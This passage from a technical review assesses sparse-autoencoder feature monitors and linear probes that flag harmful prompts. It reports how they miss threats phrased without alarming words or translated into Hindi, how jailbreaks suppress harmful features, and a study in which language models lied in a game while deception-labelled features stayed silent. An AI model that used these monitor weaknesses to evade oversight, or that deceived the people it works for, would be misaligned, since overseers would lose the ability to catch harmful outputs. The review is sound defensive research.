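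### Errors that differ from those of other safeguards

Bricken and colleagues hoped that the failures of classifiers would not correlate strongly with those of fine-tuning and system prompts, so that developers could stack the methods. This was a hope about classifiers in general, not about sparse features in particular. Its value depends on the size of the correlation. If the model's own refusals fail on a share $p$ of harmful requests and the monitor fails on a share $q$, both fail on a share

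$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. With $p = q = 0.1$, both fail on 1% of harmful requests if the failures are independent, 5.5% if $\rho = 0.5$, and 10% if they always coincide.

There is reason to expect a monitor's misses to correlate somewhat with the model's failures to refuse, because the monitor may use the same features that produce refusals. Templeton and colleagues estimated that when Claude 3 Sonnet declined to explain how to make methamphetamine, a general harm feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot". According to *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that are active in the plain harmful request. A monitor that relied on those features would tend to miss the same prompts that got past the model.

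Stacking safeguards also adds false alarms. If two safeguards each block 5% of harmless prompts, and either can block a prompt alone, together they block between 5% and 10% of them.

### How NExT-Guard works

The strongest practical case for feature monitors is NExT-Guard, which Fang and colleagues published in March 2026. It reads the activations of a second model, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model from the Qwen family that normally gives a verdict on a finished text. Fang and colleagues reason that a guard which reaches the right verdict must have detected the risk along the way. If so, its activations already contain token-level warnings, and nobody has to do the expensive and subjective work of labeling single tokens. They also present using public SAEs as a saving, although in their main experiments they trained an SAE on the guard itself.

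To find the relevant features, they drew safe and unsafe conversations at random from the training portions of public safety datasets. They wrote each one in a plain format with the label "User:", because the special tokens that usually separate turns have abnormally large activations that can disturb an SAE. In their view the examples need not cover every kind of harm, as long as there are enough of them to average out irrelevant content. From each feature's highest activation in every conversation they computed the score $s_j$ given earlier. The 32 features with the highest scores form the set $S$. At token $t$ of a new answer, the risk score is

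$$c_t = \sum_{j \in S} s_j\, v_j(y_t),$$

where $v_j(y_t)$ is the strength of feature $j$ at that token. The developer sets the stopping threshold for $c_t$ to balance missed harm against needless interruptions.

Two hypothetical features illustrate how the selection treats words. One responds to the word "kill" and the other to an intention to harm someone. Each has a fixed strength whenever it is active.

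| | "Kill" feature | Intent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active in unsafe conversations | 50% | 36% |
| Active in safe conversations | 2% | 0% |
| Strength when active | 8 | 6 |
| Mean in unsafe and safe conversations | 4.00 and 0.16 | 2.16 and 0 |
| Standard deviation in unsafe and safe conversations | 4.00 and 1.12 | 2.88 and 0 |

Their scores are

$$s_{\text{kill}} = \frac{4.00 - 0.16}{4.00 + 1.12} = 0.75, \qquad s_{\text{intent}} = \frac{2.16 - 0}{2.88 + 0} = 0.75.$$

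The word feature makes mistakes and the intent feature makes none, but they rank equally because the word feature covers more of the unsafe examples. If the monitor uses both, the question about killing a frozen Python process gets a risk score of $0.75 \times 8 = 6$ at the word "kill". The plainly worded question about poisoning an aunt gets $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$ if only the intent feature responds. Any threshold low enough to flag the poisoning question therefore also flags the Python question. A larger sample would not help, because averaging removes words that are equally common in safe and unsafe conversations, and "kill" is more common in unsafe ones.

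Another limitation of the weighted sum is that each chosen feature can only raise the risk score, because features with the highest $s_j$ have positive weights and the strength of a sparse feature is never negative. NExT-Guard therefore can't offset "kill" with a negative weight on a "software" feature, as a logistic regression could. It can account for harmless context only if the chosen features themselves respond to it.

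Fang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders from layers 9, 18 and 27 of the guard model, and accuracy was about 20 points higher on average at layer 18 than at layer 9. Early layers already carry information about which words are present, so the gain suggests that the later features depend on more than the words. However, the comparison used ordinary test sets, so it can't show how the later features respond to an alarming word in a harmless sentence.

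### How accurate it is

Fang and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the monitor flags). NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on three sets of responses. The best supervised streaming guards, which learn from labels for individual tokens, averaged 84.4 and 77.0.

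The lead on prompts depends on a setting of the rival system. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the same guard family, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Fang and colleagues' figures for the 4-billion-parameter version are within about a point of its loose-mode results. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) lists its strict-mode results for both prompts and responses.

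| F1 | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, as given by Fang and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis prompts | 88.9 | 74.3 | 85.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 84.0 | 79.1 | 86.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.5 |
| **Mean, prompts** | 90.8 | 83.8 | 90.7 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 88.8 | 63.7 | 67.6 |
| BeaverTails responses | 81.2 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 82.9 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
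| **Mean, responses** | 84.3 | 77.0 | 78.9 |

In strict mode, which according to the Qwen3Guard report suits the stricter labelling policy of Aegis, the competing model is only 0.1 points behind NExT-Guard on prompts. NExT-Guard has a clear lead on responses, but only because of its results on SafeRLHF. The competing model in strict mode does slightly better on the other two sets.

One of the prompt sets, *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), can't reveal false alarms. *AEGIS* (2024) describes all 100 prompts in the set as clearly unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every text would score 100%.

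On ordinary test sets, a weighted sum of 32 features, with no training on token labels, performs nearly as well as guards trained for the task. But such test sets can't show whether the features rely on spurious word cues.

### Whether it avoids keyword errors

Fang and colleagues argue that supervised streaming guards overfit to single tokens and trigger on isolated keywords, while the features in their own guard, NExT-Guard, respond to risk in context. Their main evidence is a test of timing on 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe passage was easy to locate. People marked the tokens with explicit risky content, and the researchers compared the first marked token with the point at which each guard intervened. NExT-Guard's interventions were distributed much like the marked starting points. Two supervised guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, intervened earlier, which Fang and colleagues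 consider consistent with triggering on keywords.

Early intervention can have other causes. Kavumba and colleagues describe an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing explicit has appeared yet, but the likely continuation is dangerous, so a guard could reasonably stop there. Detectors of explicit words also have an advantage in the test, because the annotators marked explicit content as the correct place to stop. Every response in the test contained unsafe content, so no intervention could count as a false alarm on a harmless text.

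The design of NExT-Guard is also in tension with the argument. Fang and colleagues chose max-pooling because keywords often trigger risks. Max-pooling favours features that activate strongly at some point in an unsafe conversation, as a feature for an alarming word does.

The NExT-Guard paper also gives examples in which Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream stops too early, while NExT-Guard's features activate on the risky passage. It shows that features with higher scores $s_j$ tend to have better precision and recall for categories such as violence and privacy, and presents this as a sign that the features are more than keyword triggers. A feature that only detects a word could produce the same result if the word is common in that category and rare elsewhere. A test on hard benign prompts (harmless prompts with alarming words), or on harmless responses with such words, would settle the matter, but neither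 the main experiments nor the appendices include one.

Kavumba and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a supervised alternative to NExT-Guard, on harmless responses that share many words with unsafe requests, based on the XSTest questions. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream wrongly flagged 4.6% of them in strict mode and 5.4% in loose mode. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 7.1%. Supervised guards do make this mistake, but not often enough on this test to support a broad claim that they judge by keywords. NExT-Guard has no comparable figure.

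*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an attempt to prevent this problem with pairs of similarly structured training prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which stop the model from treating "make" as a sign of danger. The model could still learn to treat "bomb" that way from this pair, because the word appears only in the unsafe prompt. Preventing that would also require harmless training prompts about bombs.

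### Separating close concepts

NExT-Guard selects features by comparing unsafe conversations with safe ones that may be about something else. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead compared each risky query with a version in which a language model had removed one concept and kept everything else as close as possible to the original. They trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used 10,000 of these pairs to find 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror, for which they produced written explanations.

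Suppose that a feature is active on $a$ of the $n$ original queries for a concept and on $b$ of the rewritten ones. Weng and colleagues kept it if

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} > 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{n} > 0.2.$$

A feature that is active on 300 of 1,000 originals and 60 of the rewrites has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.30, so it passes. A feature for a common verb fails because it is active on nearly all texts of both kinds, which gives it a precision of about 0.5. The recall threshold is low because each feature usually covers only a small part of a broad concept.

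Comparing a text with a rewrite that removes the concept is a better filter than comparing unrelated texts, since the two versions share their style and most of their content. But it doesn't separate concepts from words, because the usual way to remove a concept is to remove the words that name it. In one pair, a description of a shooting game mentions "terrorist organizations" in the original and "enemy forces" in the rewrite. A feature for the word "terrorist" would distinguish the two versions just as well as a feature for the concept of terrorism. Both versions also describe a harmless game, so the pair tests for the subject of terrorism, not for harm.

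In a smaller experiment in the same work, Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites, given only their addresses, and recorded the activity of three features whose explanations all concerned adult content. They repeated this with 20 ordinary websites and 20 invented addresses that resembled the pornographic ones. One feature was mostly inactive on the invented addresses, apart from some that the model seems to have taken for real sites. The other two followed patterns in the addresses themselves. The similar explanations did not show whether a feature depended on knowledge of a site or on the look of its address. Even the first feature was barely active for OnlyFans, which the model confidently described as an adult site.

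The explanations also describe the features only roughly. With the best of three labelling models, the average correlation between the activations predicted from an explanation and the real ones was 0.33, so a typical explanation accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Weng and colleagues treated any correlation above 0.2 as interpretable. The number of safety features they found also depended heavily on the SAE's settings. At one layer they found 366 when 20 features could be active at a token, 1,160 when 200 could, and none when 2,000 could.

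Their analysis of a request to sell a child for sex gives the clearest sign that some features represent more than single words. When the request was in English, features for words such as "sex" were active in early layers, features for sexual exploitation and trafficking were active in middle layers, and the model refused. When it was in Hindi, the features for the word "sex" were still active, but the activation of one exploitation feature fell from 0.62 to zero, two others weakened, and the model gave a harmful answer. A monitor based on the feature that fell to zero would have missed the Hindi request, as the model's safety training did.

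Weng and colleagues report that features associated with serious risks are often active when a model refuses a harmless request, though they do not give a rate. A monitor built on those features would flag some of the same harmless requests that the model already refuses.

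## The objection that sparse features often detect words, not harm

The case for feature monitors depends on a feature labelled "violence" responding to violence. The objection is that it may respond only to words for violence. A monitor built on it would then flag harmless uses of those words and miss threats that don't use them. The way SAEs learn and the way developers choose features both make this likely. Most of the evidence comes from general text or from features for reasoning, so it applies to safety monitors only by analogy.

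### Why training favours words

An SAE learns to reconstruct each token's activation vector separately. The token itself accounts for much of that vector, because its embedding enters the residual stream at the start and later layers only add to it. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) compared each token's vector in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with the vector the model computes from only the last few tokens. Three tokens were generally enough for a close match, even in later layers. An SAE can therefore remove much of its reconstruction error by learning features for short strings of words.

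Training also favors features for common words because it sums the error over all tokens. The total error a feature removes is roughly the error it removes each time it is active multiplied by how often it is active. Suppose a feature for a common word is active at one token in 10,000 and removes 1 unit of error each time, while a feature for harmful intent is active at one token in a million and removes 5 units. Over a million tokens, the word feature removes 100 units and the intent feature removes 5. Frequencies vary even more in real text than in this example. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short word sequences are over a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length, and that SAEs reconstruct common words more accurately than rare ones.

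The sparsity penalty may also favour words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show this in a simplified model. They write an activation vector as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait" in step-by-step reasoning, and $g$ is the part that varies with phrasing. The vector $g$ is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, which are perpendicular to one another, so without a penalty it could rebuild $h$ perfectly. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every component of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The expected squared length that survives from the varying part is at most

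$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, if $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and there are 100 varying directions, the cue's component shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, and at most 5.4% of their combined squared length remains. With 400 varying directions, less than 0.01% remains.

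In a safety monitor, the cue could be the word "poison" and the varying part could be the many ways to describe a plan to poison someone. But the argument fails if the language model has one stable direction for harmful intent, because the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the word. The general harm feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that some models have such directions. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for experiments because it leaves out how real SAEs learn their dictionaries.

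### How many features depend on words

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, 35% to 45% of features mainly rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common pairs. In layer 8 of 12, 76% of features were active on at least one token shown without context. A minority were active on none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features had more interesting meanings.

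Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i + W^{\mathrm{lookup}}_t,$$

where $W^{\mathrm{lookup}}_t$ is the vector for the current token $t$. The table handles the part that depends on the token alone, so the features can specialise in context. These SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating, where 1 meant a single-token feature and 5 deep meaning, average complexity rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type of SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. The raters scored only 20 features per SAE, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the result preliminary.

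A stricter count gives much lower numbers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for those that respond to one whole word and its variants. The word had to fill at least 60% of a feature's top 20 tokens, and the second-strongest activation had to be at least 30% below the strongest. GPT-2 Small had 364 such features, 91% of them in the first layer. That is 0.12% of the 294,912 features across its 12 layers. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide by the size of a single layer's dictionary. By the same single-layer measure, the larger Gemma-2-9B had only 0.14%.

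The two results are compatible because a feature can respond to several related words rather than just one. A feature that responds to "kill", "murder" and "stab" would not meet Cho and colleagues' definition, but it would still flag a question about killing a Python process. Their count is therefore weak evidence about false alarms. The estimates by Dooms and Wilhelm are more relevant, but they come from one small model and one family of SAEs.

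Cho and colleagues also show that a model can use a word feature. When they removed such features, the model's score for the corresponding token fell in 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer. Steering experiments therefore cannot establish that a feature represents a concept just by showing that it influences the output.

### A test on supposed reasoning features

Ma and colleagues tested whether features that seem to represent reasoning respond to the reasoning itself or to words that often accompany it. Earlier researchers had found such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text, but the solutions also contain characteristic words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

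They took reasoning texts from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary web text from a third. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. For every feature they computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation. They then selected the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates for each combination of model, layer and collection. NExT-Guard chooses its safety features by a similar rule.

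For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. They also tried pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. If a feature represents reasoning, inserting "wait" into a news story should not activate it.

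Across 22 combinations of model, layer and collection, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. The table gives the number of features out of 100 for six of these combinations. An effect is large if $d$ between the altered and original texts is at least 0.8, and negligible if $d$ is below 0.2 or the difference is not statistically significant.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium or small effect | Negligible effect |
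|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | mathematics | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | general questions | 33 | 23 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | mathematics | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | general questions | 47 | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | mathematics | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | general questions | 25 | 34 | 41 |

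The headline range includes small effects, and each feature's class depends on the kind of insertion that worked best. For large effects alone, the share in the main experiments was between 23% and 66%.

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the features in the last column, which they call context-dependent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and examples, guessed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contained no reasoning but raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, then used all the evidence to judge whether the feature was genuine.

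None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. Many of the features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given". This test is much harsher than inserting words. Even a classifier that is usually right could fail after ten rounds of deliberate search, so the result does not show how often these features go wrong on ordinary text.

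The study shows that a large difference in a feature's activation between two groups of texts is poor evidence that the feature represents what the groups are named after. Ma and colleagues tested no safety features, so the study does not show what share of them respond to words. That share could well be lower than for reasoning features, because reasoning can occur in a text on any subject, while many kinds of harm have their own subject, such as explosives, which a single feature may represent more easily. Inserting "cyanide" into a recipe should activate a feature for poisons, and this is a fault only if a monitor treats that feature as proof of harm. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. If the same is true of harmful intent, a classifier that combines features might still detect it.

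### How selection adds word features

A dictionary with good features for harm is of little use if the developer picks other features. Developers often choose features using examples of harmful and harmless text. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compared how often features were active in harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts, to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards safer answers. Of the ten most influential features, four responded to safety-relevant content or to stock phrases such as "Sure, here's" and "I cannot provide a". The other six responded to conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Steering with these features improved the model's safety scores on jailbreak prompts, but a monitor that treated "Sure, here's" as a sign of harm would flag many helpful answers.

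A relevance check can remove some of these. *SAFER* (2025) describes a method that selects features whose activation differs strongly between preferred and rejected answers, uses GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety, and keeps only those with the top rating. This would remove a feature for "Thank you for sharing" but probably keep one for the word "bomb".

Other developers start from a list of words. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms to GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They took either the five most strongly activated features or the ten that were active on the most tokens, then discarded any whose automatic label seemed irrelevant, which left three to eight features per layer. A list of insults can't show whether a feature detects the words or the abuse, because it has no sentences that quote an insult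 or use it as a joke.

Word features may suit Goyal and colleagues' goal of making the models' output less toxic. But one version of their method changes the model's activations only if a toxic feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum on at least one token. This trigger is in effect a feature monitor with max-pooling. If its features respond to words, a victim's report that quotes an insult will set it off as easily as the insult itself. Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity, fluency and general ability, none of which measures how often this happens.

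Labels are a third starting point, but a feature with a good label score may still be a word feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features can look interpretable even when the SAE comes from an untrained language model with random weights. According to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), features from such models tend to respond to simple things, such as one particular token. Such a feature is easy to describe and predict, so its label scores well. The label may also omit the word, as did the automatic descriptions of 36% of the single-word features that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

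Features labelled as detecting deception may stay inactive when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed 38 language models in a game that rewarded them for lying about which team they were on, and every model lied at least once. When the researchers examined such lies with public SAEs for Google's Gemma models, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. This would be expected if the features respond to text about deception, since a player who lies about its team has no reason to mention deception. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran few trials, and they call their findings preliminary.

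DeLeeuw and colleagues ranked features by mean difference, using 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade on inside information. The features that best separated compliance from refusal had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". They suggest that such features capture ethical decision-making, but the labels describe the subject and format of a trade, so the features could equally reflect differences in wording.

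### ConceptGuard

ConceptGuard, a guardrail that Aswal and Hudelot (2025) introduced under an earlier name in *LLMSymGuard*, combines several of these choices. They trained an SAE on the attention output of the first block of Llama-3.2-1B. At that stage the model has only just converted the tokens into vectors, and the attention output is a weighted mixture of the vectors for the tokens so far. A feature there can respond to which words occur together, but to little else.

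The SAE was trained on 1,500 harmful prompts, all beginning with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario". Of its 8,192 features, 473 were kept because their average activation was high enough. Aswal and Hudelot measured how varied each feature's top 100 tokens were, and GPT-4.1 used the same tokens to sort the features into 339 "junk" and 134 "rich" features. One junk feature activated most strongly on the word "here" in the fixed opening. One rich feature responded to terms for crime, law enforcement and evading the police.

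The sorting removes features that activate on filler words, but it cannot remove those that activate on words like "police", because a feature counts as rich when it activates on meaningful words. The selection also used no harmless prompts, so a feature equally active in crime fiction and in criminal plans would pass. Of the 134 rich features, 131 were strongly active on prompts in the broad category of illegal and dangerous activities.

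Aswal and Hudelot then turned the rich features into blocking rules and tested them on harmful prompts from a public dataset and harmless general-purpose prompts written by GPT-4.1. Blocking a prompt when any rich feature passed its threshold stopped 92.8% of the harmful prompts and 91.2% of the harmless ones. The best rule required at least eight rich features to pass their thresholds on the same token. It stopped 78.8% of the harmful prompts and 21.6% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a guard model of similar size, stopped 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

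The harmless prompts were general-purpose queries, so the 21.6% figure doesn't measure how the rule treats harmless prompts with alarming words. Aswal and Hudelot also tested only the first block, so it's unclear how much of the error comes from using that block. They describe the system as a proof of concept and plan to study other layers.

### Harmful text that a feature misses

A feature can also fail to activate when it should. Looking at the texts that activate it can't reveal this fault, because the missed texts are not among them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. To measure it, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short examples for a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

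One test covered 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't explain these misses. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples.

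Most features scored well, with average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages probably overstate the sensitivity of features used for safety monitoring. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and features that need more than about ten tokens of context, and a feature for planning a poisoning could be both that rare and that dependent on context. The new texts also resembled the old ones and often repeated the key word. In one illustration, the examples and the new texts for a feature all mention watermelon. A feature that detects only a word can therefore have perfect sensitivity on this test and still miss every threat phrased without that word.

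One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. When one concept is a special case of another, the sparsity penalty can lead the SAE to switch off the general feature whenever the specific one is active. Suppose a text about nerve agents should activate a "weapon" feature and a "nerve agent" feature, each with strength 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, and that the two vectors are perpendicular. The penalty is $2\lambda$. If the SAE instead includes the weapon direction in the nerve agent feature, that one feature with strength $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The weapon feature still activates on rifles and grenades, so its top examples and label look right, but it does not activate on nerve agents.

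A developer can compensate for absorption by including the specific features in the monitor, but only if the developer knows they exist. Larger dictionaries make this harder because they split concepts into more pieces. Goyal and colleagues found that this splitting made their detoxification less effective.

### Later layers and longer spans

Features that detect words are common, but many features respond to more than words. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the bridge and code-flaw features activated across languages or media. In Qwen, an exploitation feature stopped activating in Hindi while features for the word "sex" stayed active, so a dictionary can separate a word from a more abstract concept.

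How often features detect words also depends on the layer. Ma and colleagues found that features' 30 strongest tokens accounted for a smaller share of their total activation in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B than in the early or late ones. Cho and colleagues found most of GPT-2's single-word features in its first layer. ConceptGuard used the first block, which was therefore a poor choice for avoiding word cues, and we can infer little from its results about monitors that use middle layers. However, such monitors may still rely on word cues, since Ma and colleagues found word-driven reasoning features in middle and later layers.

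Another possibility is to change what the SAE has to reconstruct. In *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that reconstructing single tokens rewards details of wording and format, which then compete with meaning for a limited number of active features. Their SAEs instead receive the average of the language model's activation vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average, while another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model has processed separately. Neighbouring passages often share a subject but not exact wording, so features for the subject should help more with this prediction than features for wording.

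Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs and two token-level ones on the same billion tokens of activations from Qwen3.5-9B. They then drew 1,000 random features from each and counted those whose strongest examples shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. These made up 34.8% of the features for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE. They also tested how well the SAEs could find another passage from the same document that had few words in common with the first. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level SAE.

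The most relevant test concerned backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. When the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. Yet on the original passages, which covered backtracking and other kinds of reasoning, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall. A developer who tested only on ordinary text would have chosen the SAE that depended on the cue words.

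Wang and colleagues did not test features for harm, and averaging has drawbacks for a safety monitor. A ten-token threat makes up 2% of the average over a 512-token chunk, so a long harmless passage could hide it. A monitor would also have to wait for a chunk to fill before judging it, so the method is less suitable for stopping an answer while the model is still writing it. Averaging also does not remove word cues by itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preserves surface details along with meaning, and about two-thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still failed their test for high-level concepts.

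## Whether trained probes escape the same problem

Trained probes can also learn spurious cues from skewed word counts, as the toxicity classifiers did, because they are trained on labelled examples. Dense probes do have an advantage as monitors, because they can use information about harmful intent that may be spread over many sparse features or missing from the dictionary. They also need little extra compute, since the language model has already computed the activations. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built probes for their commercial models.

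### High scores that did not carry over

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes on last-token activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe learned to separate a public collection of harmful prompts from a collection of harmless ones, and was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

The probes did much worse on new collections. For this test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes recognised at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43% of those in AdvBench. In the worst cases they recognised almost none. On Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, accuracy was between 79% and 95%, so the probes missed harmful prompts more often than they raised false alarms.

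Grammar may explain much of this. Alpaca is mostly instructions, while the two harmful training sets are mostly questions, so a probe could separate them by classifying questions as harmful. Such a probe would miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly instructions.

A naive Bayes classifier with no access to the language model did almost as well on familiar data. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts, then combines the ratios as if the words were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the words alone are nearly enough to pass the usual test. The probes may not have relied on the same words, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. But probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, also reached 94% to 98%, so passing the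 test requires little understanding.

### Prompts with the harm removed

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones, then tested them on these cleaned prompts. Every cleaned prompt should be classified as harmless, so an accuracy of 24% means the probe flagged 76% of them as harmful. GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing. The table gives the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

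| Model | Accuracy, cleaned | Flagged, cleaned | Accuracy, paraphrased | Flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4% | 75.6% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 79.4% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 73.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The cleaned prompts no longer contain the alarming words, so those words cannot explain why the probes flagged them. This suggests that the probes respond to phrasing, and the recovery after paraphrasing supports that reading. However, the replacements were supposed to resemble the original words in sound or form, as in "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Many cleaned prompts may therefore be odd sentences, unlike anything in the harmless training data, and paraphrasing may have helped partly by making them read normally.

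Only one of the experiments tests alarming words directly. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use words such as "kill" harmlessly. The alarming words may not be the cause, because XSTest prompts are mostly questions, and a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would flag them whatever words they contained. Wang and colleagues do not report a test on harmless questions in plain wording, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

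### Whether the activations contain the information

The harmful and harmless prompts in these training sets differed in form as well as in harm, so the probes could separate them by form. Their failures show that they relied on form, but the activations may still contain information about harm.

Wang and colleagues' own evidence favours this objection. When they asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly, including those from HarmBench, most of which the probes had missed. They conclude that the limitation lies in the probes rather than in the models' understanding. But a model asked to judge a prompt may compute things it would not compute while preparing an ordinary answer, so the activations a monitor normally receives may not contain that judgement.

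*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to use this difference. The method adds a 29-token instruction to classify the request after the user's message, then gives the probe the activation at the end of that instruction. This consistently improved the detection of malicious prompts. Even an instruction with a meaningless criterion improved the ranking. Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, helped the probe catch more attacks at low false-positive rates. Some of the useful information seems to become available to a linear probe only when the model is prompted to classify.

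### Training on prompts with balanced words

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, making it harder for the probes to rely on those words. The probes were logistic regressions on four base models (language models before chat training) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe received the average activation over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

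Tsatsos sorted the 450 prompts into eight groups, each with related safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested a probe on each group after training it on the other seven. The probe therefore had to judge a kind of prompt it had not seen before. A random split would have put "kill" in both the training and the test prompts.

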